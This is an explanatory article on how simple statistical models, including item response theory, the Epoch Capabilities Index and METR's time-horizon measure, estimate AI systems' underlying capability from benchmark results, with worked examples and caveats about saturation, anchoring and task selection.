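# Estimating the underlying capability of AI systems from benchmark results with simple statistical models

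## Scores, capability and the models that connect them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be multiple-choice science questions, programming problems that a computer can check, or office work that human experts grade. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it got right. Buyers, regulators and developers treat the score as a measure of the system's capability.

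Capability in that sense is a latent quantity, which people cannot observe but infer from scores because they assume it causes them. Examiners and psychologists have worked on the same problem with human test-takers for more than a century, and much of the statistics now used for AI comes from their field, psychometrics. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that AI evaluation has not yet adopted that field's habits. Developers often present benchmark results as direct measurements, but each result is an inference that depends on a usually unstated idea of what it means to be capable at the task.

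### Why a score is not the capability

The gap is easiest to see at the ends of the scale, where a percentage stops at 0 or 100 but the capability behind it can keep changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for each end. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger. OpenAI's later systems o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, so that test could not separate them either. In practice, the lowest and highest realistic scores are often above 0 and below 100. Guessing alone earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

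A benchmark can still be useful when the best systems score near its maximum. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish two conditions that are often both called "saturation". In ceiling saturation, the best two or three systems score around 95% or more, but the test still separates the others. In discriminative saturation, most systems score above 90% and the test no longer separates them. They note that on the mathematics test MATH 500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of their own proof-writing tasks, the same three systems scored 35%, 94% and 49%. DeepSeek was half a point ahead of Gemini on MATH 500 but 45 points behind on the proof task, so some of the wider spread may come from the proof task testing a different skill rather than measuring the same skill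 more finely.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmarks meant to stay challenging for years now saturate within months, so no single benchmark covers a long stretch of progress. Developers move on to harder benchmarks and rarely go back to run old systems on them. Ho and colleagues gathered results for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, including only systems with scores on more than three. Their table held 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about one in five. With so many scores missing, a simple average would make systems tested mostly on hard benchmarks look less capable than they are.

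Even a single score in the table is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort used to get the system's best performance).

### Three things people call a capability level

Statisticians usually take "underlying capability" to mean a common factor. If systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, a single hidden quantity could explain the pattern, and factor analysis is the standard way to estimate how much of the shared variation it explains. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied factor analysis to 96 configurations of frontier systems, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The same system at a different effort setting counted as a separate configuration. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and in a three-factor analysis the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance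 the benchmarks shared.

A buyer wants to know how an AI system will do on tasks nobody has tested it on. For the buyer, "capability level" is shorthand for a prediction of that performance, which can be right whether or not a single hidden factor explains the benchmark scores.

Forecasters and AI companies also often use the phrase for a level defined by its effect. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a note from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks. It models *f*, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. If people do the remaining tasks and the AI's part takes almost no time, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The note puts *f* between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which gives an uplift (the gain in working speed from AI help) of between 1.33 and 2 times. In Google's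 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the effect is harm. Google identifies the main routes by which a system could cause severe damage, and sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum a system must be able to do to make one of those routes possible.

Levels of this sort depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, created by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The August figure rises above 90% if it also includes work in which Claude did large chunks under close human direction.

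Evidence for one of these meanings does not automatically support another, as Zhu's data show. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. A structural test, with its rule fixed in advance, found that these four do not form a separate factor and that a single factor was enough for all twelve. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a three-factor model accounted for 81%. That margin is modest, and it reversed when Zhu replaced the linear methods with tree-based ones, which fitted worse overall. Still, someone who had run only the structural test would have concluded that a single number loses no information. As Zhu acknowledges, both tests use data from one leaderboard, so they do not show how the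 systems would do in actual professional work.

Inferring AI's effects from benchmark scores is even harder than inferring capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Few benchmarks are closer to the daily work of AI research, but Anthropic holds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Google likewise allows its research-related levels to be judged partly by the acceleration it observes in its own work. Outsiders cannot easily check such internal evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent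 evaluators monitor these figures, which would help but would not provide a way to convert between them and benchmark scores.

### The logistic curve and item response theory

To get from a capability level to a score, or to any other outcome, one needs a link: an assumed curve that turns the level into the expected result. The usual choice is the logistic curve, written σ:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

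It is S-shaped. Whatever number goes in, a value between 0 and 1 comes out, which suits a probability or a percentage score. Running the curve backwards gives the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Three values are worth remembering. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, since the odds are even. A score of 73% has a logit of about 1, and 88% of about 2. Below the middle the signs flip, so 27% is about −1. Equal steps in the logit shrink towards the ends when one reads them as percentages. Going from 50% to 73% is one step, and so is going from 95% to 98%. If the logistic curve is the right link, those last three points near the ceiling reflect as much extra capability as 23 points in the middle. (That "if" matters most near the ceiling, where a few wrong entries in the answer key can swamp the difference.)

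Researchers choose the logistic curve mostly for practical reasons. Ho and colleagues start from the idea that scores rise roughly in line with capability except where a test is far too hard or far too easy, and the logistic is a smooth version of that. They add that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape over time and as computing power increases. METR uses the same curve to link AI progress to the automated share of research, reasoning that it is the simplest function with outputs between 0 and 1. Choosing a logistic does not determine how steep the curve is, which has to be estimated from data. On METR's assumptions, a rise in automation from 50% to 73%, one unit on the logit scale, takes between about 4 and 67 times more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

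Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, puts the logistic curve to work on single questions. Its two-parameter formula is

P(correct) = σ( a(θ − b) )

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope, *a*, is what psychometricians call discrimination. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time; with a slope of 2, 88% of the time. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the question separates test-takers above its difficulty from those below it, and a slope near zero hardly separates them at all. The model is called "two-parameter" after the two numbers attached to each question, *a* and *b*; θ is not counted.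 All three are unknown in advance, so the statistician estimates them by finding the values that make the whole table of right and wrong answers most probable.

Most AI evaluations report a simple average instead. Jo and Wilson point out that averaging also has a theory behind it, classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question counts the same. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same results. For example, a test might have two questions of difficulty 0, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5. System A gets only the steep question right, and system B gets only the shallow one right. Both average 50%, but the abilities that best fit the formula are about +0.86 for A and −0.86 for B, because success on the steep question is much stronger evidence of ability. Whether A is really more capable depends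 on what "ability" means, which is disputed.

Averaging doesn't require assuming a curve that relates capability to scores, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Item response theory requires more assumptions, but they are worth making when systems have answered different questions, because its estimates account for how hard each system's questions were.

Ho and colleagues apply the same equation to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, replacing the chance of a correct answer with the benchmark score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single capability score for each system, is based on this version.

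### Low-complexity models and simulators

The equation of Ho and colleagues is a good example of a low-complexity model, meaning a statistical model that can be written in one or two equations and makes few assumptions about each system or test. It assumes that each system has one capability number, that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and that a logistic function links these numbers to the expected score. Fitting the model to a table of scores gives estimates of all these numbers, along with an expected score for every pairing of system and benchmark, including pairings nobody has run. The fit does not use dates, computing budgets or any theory of why systems improve.

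A simulator computes future AI progress step by step from many assumed causes. It starts with present values and expected trends for things like computing power, research staff and AI's skill at research, applies assumed equations for how each affects the others, and produces a path through time with dates for milestones. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, simulates AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Its main output is how fast that process runs, and it states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Epoch AI describes a similar loop in GATE, a simulator of AI's effect on the economy, in which investment pays for computing power, which trains and runs more capable AI, which automates more work. In the documentation, Epoch AI warns that GATE's numerical predictions are far less reliable than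 the broad patterns it produces, and that its output cannot be trusted for some parameter settings.

Parameter count is a misleading measure of a model's complexity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by METR's count, while the model of Ho and colleagues has 253 (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two that they fix to anchor the scale). Yet the second model is much simpler, because all its parameters play the same few roles in a single repeated equation, and there are about five observed scores for each parameter. In the AI Futures Model, nearly every parameter comes with a separate claim about how the world works, and for many of those claims there is little data that could prove them wrong.

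A model's complexity depends on how much structure its builder assumes and how well data constrain that structure, and a model can do well on one count and badly on the other. METR's alternative to the AI Futures Model assumes very little structure, with 8 parameters and two equations, but it is still a small simulator because it steps forward through time from assumed causes. METR calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" and doubts that anyone can test the model against the past, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Data also constrain some parts of the larger statistical model better than others. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems had yet scored well on them and most of the results lay on the flat lower end of the curve.

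METR notes that more complex models can be more accurate, but can also be more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting (matching accidents in the data) and harder to understand. Whether the added complexity helps probably depends on what the model is used for. It might be used to rank two AI systems tested on different benchmarks, to predict a score on a benchmark nobody has run, or to estimate when AI will be able to do most AI research. Simulators are not designed for the first of these. Can simple models do better than detailed ones at any of these jobs, and if so, which?

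## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Ranking two AI systems that took different benchmarks requires knowing how the benchmarks compare, and the best evidence for that is the scores of systems that took both. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the systems' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. They liken this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings. A puzzle's rating rises when strong players fail to solve it, and a player's rating rises with the difficulty of the puzzles they solve. After enough attempts, one can compare two players who never tried the same puzzle.

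### The equation and the fit

For a system *m* and a benchmark *b*, the expected score is

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

Here C_m is the system's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues take the slope to reflect how varied a benchmark's tasks are. If all the tasks are about equally hard, systems go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a narrow range of capability, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower slope.

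The 1,324 scores come from Epoch AI's public collection. Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations using a consistent set-up. The rest come from outside sources, which often used different prompts and tools for different systems. Ho and colleagues required more than three scores per system because a system with three or fewer does little to connect one benchmark with another. They also left out software built around a system to do well on a single test, and their main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards.

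They fit the equation by least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all 1,324 scores and adds up the squared errors. The total also includes a penalty that grows with the squares of the parameters, known as L² regularisation, with a strength of 0.1. The computer then adjusts the values until the total stops falling, which takes a few seconds. Because a logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, a higher capability would always fit slightly better for a system with a perfect score on every benchmark it took. Without the penalty, its estimate would grow without limit.

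Unlike many leaderboards, the method doesn't require running new evaluations or collecting votes from users, as Epoch AI notes in a plain-language account of it.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores do not determine where zero lies on the capability scale, or how long a unit is. Adding the same amount δ to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because

(C_m + δ) − (D_b + δ) = C_m − D_b

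One can also stretch or shrink the scale. Dividing every capability and difficulty by some number *k*, and multiplying every slope by *k*, gives

kα_b (C_m/k − D_b/k) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

and again every predicted score stays where it was. A negative *k* even turns the scale upside down, so that stronger systems get lower numbers. More data would not help, since all these versions predict exactly the same scores.

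By convention, Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0, which fixes the shift, and its slope to 1, which fixes the stretch and the direction. This reduces the model's free parameters from 255 to 253. With the slope set to 1, a system expected to score 50% on WinoGrande would be expected to score 73% if its capability rose by one unit. GPT-5, at its high effort setting, has an estimated capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60, so their expected scores on WinoGrande are about 93% and 83%.

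In principle, anchoring the scale to another benchmark changes only the units. But when Ho and colleagues tried it, the estimates moved a little, probably because the penalty depends on the absolute size of the numbers.

### Three systems and two benchmarks

In an invented example of the whole procedure, benchmark A is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Systems 1 and 2 have scores on both A and a second benchmark, B, while system 3 has a score only on B.

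| | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| System 2 | 88% | 73% | 2 |
| System 3 | not tested | 50% | 1.5 |

Since A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, a system's capability is simply the logit of its score on A. The logit of 73% is about 1 and that of 88% is about 2, which gives the capabilities of systems 1 and 2. Their scores on B have logits of about −1 and 1, so

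α_B (1 − D_B) = −1

α_B (2 − D_B) = 1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a slope of 2. Substituting 2 into either line gives a difficulty of 1.5. System 3 scored 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, 1.5. Its predicted score on A, which it never took, is σ(1.5), or about 82%.

A plain average would put systems 1 and 3 level at 50%. The common scale puts system 3 clearly ahead. It scored 50% on B, compared with 27% for system 1, and its predicted score on A is 82%, compared with system 1's 73%.

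The result depends on enough systems having taken both benchmarks. If only system 1 had taken both, its 27% on B would fit a slope of 2 with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 1 with a difficulty of 2 equally well. System 3's capability could then be 1.5 or 2, and we couldn't tell which from the table. When Ho and colleagues relaxed their rule to include systems tested on fewer benchmarks, most estimates stayed similar, but more systems had implausibly high or low ones.

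One doubtful score can also affect the estimates for other systems. Suppose a better prompt had raised system 1's score on B from 27% to 40%. B's estimated slope would then be about 1.4 and its difficulty about 1.3. System 3's estimated capability would fall to 1.3 and its predicted score on A to 78%, although nobody had retested it.

The example has five scores and five unknowns, so the equation can reproduce every score exactly. With 1,324 scores and 253 unknowns, it cannot fit them all exactly. The size of the remaining errors shows how well a single capability number summarises the results.

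### How well the equation fits

Ho and colleagues report R² for each benchmark, where 1 means that the predicted scores match the real ones and 0 means that they do no better than the benchmark's average score. The mean R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple equation, but they cover only scores that were used to fit it. Predicting scores left out of the fit is harder and needs a separate test.

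The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which has the same number of parameters as the logistic curve. Its overall R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve.

They also checked the ranking of systems against experience and found it sensible. For example, GPT-5 ranked above o3. This is weak evidence, because a list ordered by release date would often pass the same check.

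On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, the equation overestimates the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimates that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires systems to interpret images, Gemini systems do better than predicted and several Claude systems do worse. Ho and colleagues treat these errors as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images. If so, the single number doesn't capture a real difference between the two companies' systems, even if it predicts scores well on average.

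### The trend at the frontier

Placing every system on one scale let Ho and colleagues fit a line through the frontier, meaning the systems that had the highest capability when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. The capability estimates don't use release dates, so the steady rise was not built in. It does depend on the logistic curve, which defines what counts as an equal step on the scale, and with a different curve the trend might not be straight.

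The choice of benchmarks hardly affects the slope. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks, the median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date matters more, since adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the slope to 0.42, which is outside the original interval. That interval reflects the scatter around one line, so the trend is less certain than the interval implies if the choice of period is in doubt.

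The scale also allows a rough split of progress into its sources. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute (the computing power used to train a system):

C_m = k ln F_m + b

Here F_m is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Systems in the same family share their algorithms and data, so comparing them gives an estimate of *k*, which measures how much capability rises with compute. Three families of Meta's LLaMA systems gave an average *k* of 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50, because it depends heavily on *k*, which differs between families. Using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a factor of about 20.

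### Why new benchmarks look too hard

The estimated difficulties of the hardest benchmarks are well above the estimated capabilities of the best systems of late 2025. They are probably too high, because most scores on these benchmarks lie on the flat lower end of the curve. Suppose the best system scores 2% on a new benchmark. The logit of 2% is about −3.9, which fits either a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty 3.9 units above the system's capability, or one with a slope of 4 and a difficulty only 1 unit above it. If the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, it would take about seven years to reach 50% in the first case and less than two in the second.

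Only scores from further up the curve would settle the question. The likely error is also mostly in one direction, because a score near zero shows that the benchmark's difficulty exceeds the system's capability but puts almost no upper limit on by how much.

Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest tier. With 43% of the problems faulty, a perfect system would score about 57%, and a system that solved half of the sound problems would score about 28%. On a curve that runs up to 100%, 28% is well below the midpoint, so a fit with a slope of 1 would overestimate the difficulty by more than 0.9 units.

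### Why splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

In the least-squares fit, each system's score on a benchmark contributes one squared error, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, therefore contributes one squared error per system. If its publishers had released it as two tests of 8,000 similar questions each, it would contribute two, and the same questions would have twice the influence on the capability estimates.

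Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Fitting the curve to individual questions would remove it, since the number of questions stays the same however publishers group them. But many benchmarks publish only overall scores, and excluding them would leave out much of the range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues chose the wider range, which seems right for tracking progress over several years. As a result, their estimates depend partly on how publishers group questions into benchmarks, which they decide for unrelated reasons.

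### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to a growing set of benchmark scores. Google DeepMind funded the original research and some of its staff took part in it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product with public code.

Because the scale can be shifted and stretched freely, Epoch AI chose more convenient numbers for its index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Ho and colleagues estimated these systems at 1.81 and 2.65. That gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 points on the index, so one unit is about 24 points, and the trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The conversion is approximate, partly because the 2.65 estimate is for GPT-5 at high effort, while Epoch AI named the medium setting as its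 anchor when it launched the index.

As Epoch AI says, an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other values. Under the logistic curve, a gain of 10 points multiplies a system's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the system starts, and that factor depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To get from 20% to 80%, a system needs about 35 more points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so the frontier passes through ARC-AGI's useful range much faster.

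Epoch AI still uses the equation but now fits it with a Bayesian method instead of least squares. This method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and a system's published ECI is the average of its plausible capability values. The fit no longer uses WinoGrande to set the scale. Instead, it requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, and a linear conversion then puts the two anchor systems at 130 and 150.

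The new method also treats errors differently. In least squares, missing a score by five percentage points counts the same anywhere on the curve. Epoch AI instead assumes that scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2σ_b √( μ(1 − μ) )

where σ_b is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark (and has nothing to do with the logistic function σ). If σ_b is 0.1, the typical scatter is 10 points at an expected score of 50% but only about 4 points at 95%. A five-point miss near the ceiling therefore counts for much more than one in the middle. Benchmarks with erratic results also have less influence than they would in least squares. Splitting a benchmark still inflates its weight, though, because the fit treats the two halves as separate pieces of evidence.

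### Which scores go in

The index used nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch in 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed 59, with ECI values for 264 systems. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, including FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a set of chess puzzles, and takes scores on others from independent leaderboards. Scores on older tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande come from reports by developers, who may have selected results favorable to their systems. Epoch AI relies on its own tests and the independent leaderboards to limit that bias, since both publish unfavorable results too.

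The list contains several pairs of related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. To the extent that both benchmarks in a pair test the same thing, that thing gets double weight. When a system has scores on both the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI counts only the corrected one. FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 still enter as one benchmark and Tier 4 as another.

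METR's time horizons, which express capability as the length of task a system can complete, were added to the list after the launch. Comparing the current index with time horizons is therefore partly circular, because they are one of its inputs.

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing gets 0 and the highest achievable score becomes 1. On a test with four options per question and no known errors, a score of 40% becomes 20%. The rescaling also accounts for the faulty FrontierMath problems, as long as someone has counted them.

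A system is included only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores closer to 0 or 1 provide little information about its capability. All of an included system's scores are used, even those outside this range.

Many systems have several scores on the same benchmark, from different effort settings or different companies' servers. Epoch AI uses the highest, because it wants to measure the upper end of what a system can do. It combines results only for systems with the same name and release date, so the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o stay separate. Using the highest score is reasonable, but it has two side effects. A system's best scores on different benchmarks may come from different settings, so its ECI may not describe any setting a customer can choose. Systems with more runs also get a small advantage by chance, because the best of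 four equally good but noisy runs is on average about one standard deviation above the typical run.

### The latest values

Epoch AI gives these values for some of the systems that led the index when they came out:

| System | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (anchor) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (anchor) |
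| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before they answer). The best systems without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration slightly earlier, to April 2024.

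The record score has since risen well above those in the table. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a web page that charts Epoch AI's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. That is more than 11 points above June's 162.5 in five months, about twice the recent pace, but the two scores come from different fits. Epoch AI re-estimates every system whenever it adds new results, so a system's score can change. The original GPT-4, for example, is at 122 on Globaia's chart, four points lower than in the table.

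The two anchors make such shifts larger at the top of the scale. If new data reduced the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by a tenth, the conversion would stretch the whole scale to restore that gap to 20 points. A system at 174 would move to about 177 even if its own estimate had not changed. Measuring the November jump properly would require scores for both Claude systems from the same fit.

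## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

An ECI of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI values. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) instead measures capability in a familiar unit, time. It defines a system's 50% time horizon as how long skilled humans typically take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's horizon, for example, is about four minutes.

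Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as item response theory with human time as an outside scale. The idea is older than AI testing, and they cite the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading.

### From task length to success rate

For a system with horizon *h* and a task that takes a skilled human a time *t*, the chance of success is

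p = σ( β(log h − log t) )

This is the item response formula with log *h* in place of ability and log *t* in place of difficulty. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, only ratios matter, so going from 5 to 10 minutes is as big a step as going from 5 to 10 hours.

METR measures or estimates *t* separately from the AI's results, so it has to fit only two numbers for each system, *h* and β. It fits them as in item response theory, but gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Changing the tasks can change the estimates for every system. Adding a new system doesn't affect the estimates for older ones, unlike in the ECI, because METR fits each system separately.

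The slope here belongs to the system, whereas in the equation of Ho and colleagues it belongs to the benchmark. (A single slope for all systems predicts hidden results better on nearly every measure Nguyen and Fithian tried.)

The formula also gives horizons for other success rates. Writing it in terms of odds,

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

and solving for *t* gives the longest task on which the system succeeds at rate *p*:

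t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the results depend heavily on the slope:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 80 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

Real slopes lie in this region. A forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The slope is therefore ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, so GPT-5's were 49% longer at the 50% success rate and 25% longer at 80%.

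Because the curve is fitted with only two numbers per system, the 80% horizon can also fall when a system has got no worse at anything. METR warns that this can happen when a system improves only on very long tasks that it used to fail, which makes the fitted curve flatter. METR also says that nobody can fit a 99% horizon with existing benchmarks. Doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every system to a 98% success rate, every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

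### The tasks and the human times

METR built the original suite of 170 tasks from three collections, because no single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the systems of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest collection has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, is a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers most of the range between them.

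Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions, and a program scores the result. A short task might be to implement a function, and a long one might be to debug a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem.

METR times the tasks by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours, and METR estimates that using ordinary averages throughout would raise the average times by about 25%. For 29% of the tasks, the human attempts were missing or unusable, so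 METR uses a value supplied by an expert instead.

Excluding failed human attempts is debatable, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer. METR excludes them because people often failed for unrelated reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that including them raises horizons by 28–47%, though no variation of the analysis changes the doubling time by as much as 10%.

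In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains more broadly that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR agrees that top engineers would be faster. If they were faster by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would shrink by that factor and their growth rate would stay the same. If the timing were wrong only for long tasks, it would distort the trend as well.

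### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human. METR says it does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours, which is the most common misreading. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, describes the horizon in a note for METR as the amount of serial human labour a system can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because the work is not serial and a thousand people could do it in an hour.

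The 50% is also an average over tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly makes tasks hard for AI, and the formula treats its effect as random.

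Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world is about two minutes.

Even within software, the human in the comparison is like a new hire who has never seen the project. An experienced employee would finish many of the same tasks much sooner. A manager who needs 98% reliability can safely hand an AI only tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

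Figures from inside AI companies give some idea of how far benchmark results are from performance in daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat each group's tasks as having the length at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a slope of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

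That figure is rough because it rests on two points and on OpenAI's own estimates of task length. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arrives at about the same 80% figure for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times these figures. Part of the gap comes from measuring task length by different people's speeds. By his account, an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

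### Too few long tasks

In 2025 the best systems' horizons rose from about one hour to about five. Critics objected that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a couple of extra successes could shift the result noticeably. They cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long and none of the few between two and four. The fitted curve had to pass between those results, and it put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The task descriptions were also public, and many of the tasks were in fields where AI companies were training their systems intensively.

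METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take eight hours or longer, up from 14. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty in the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

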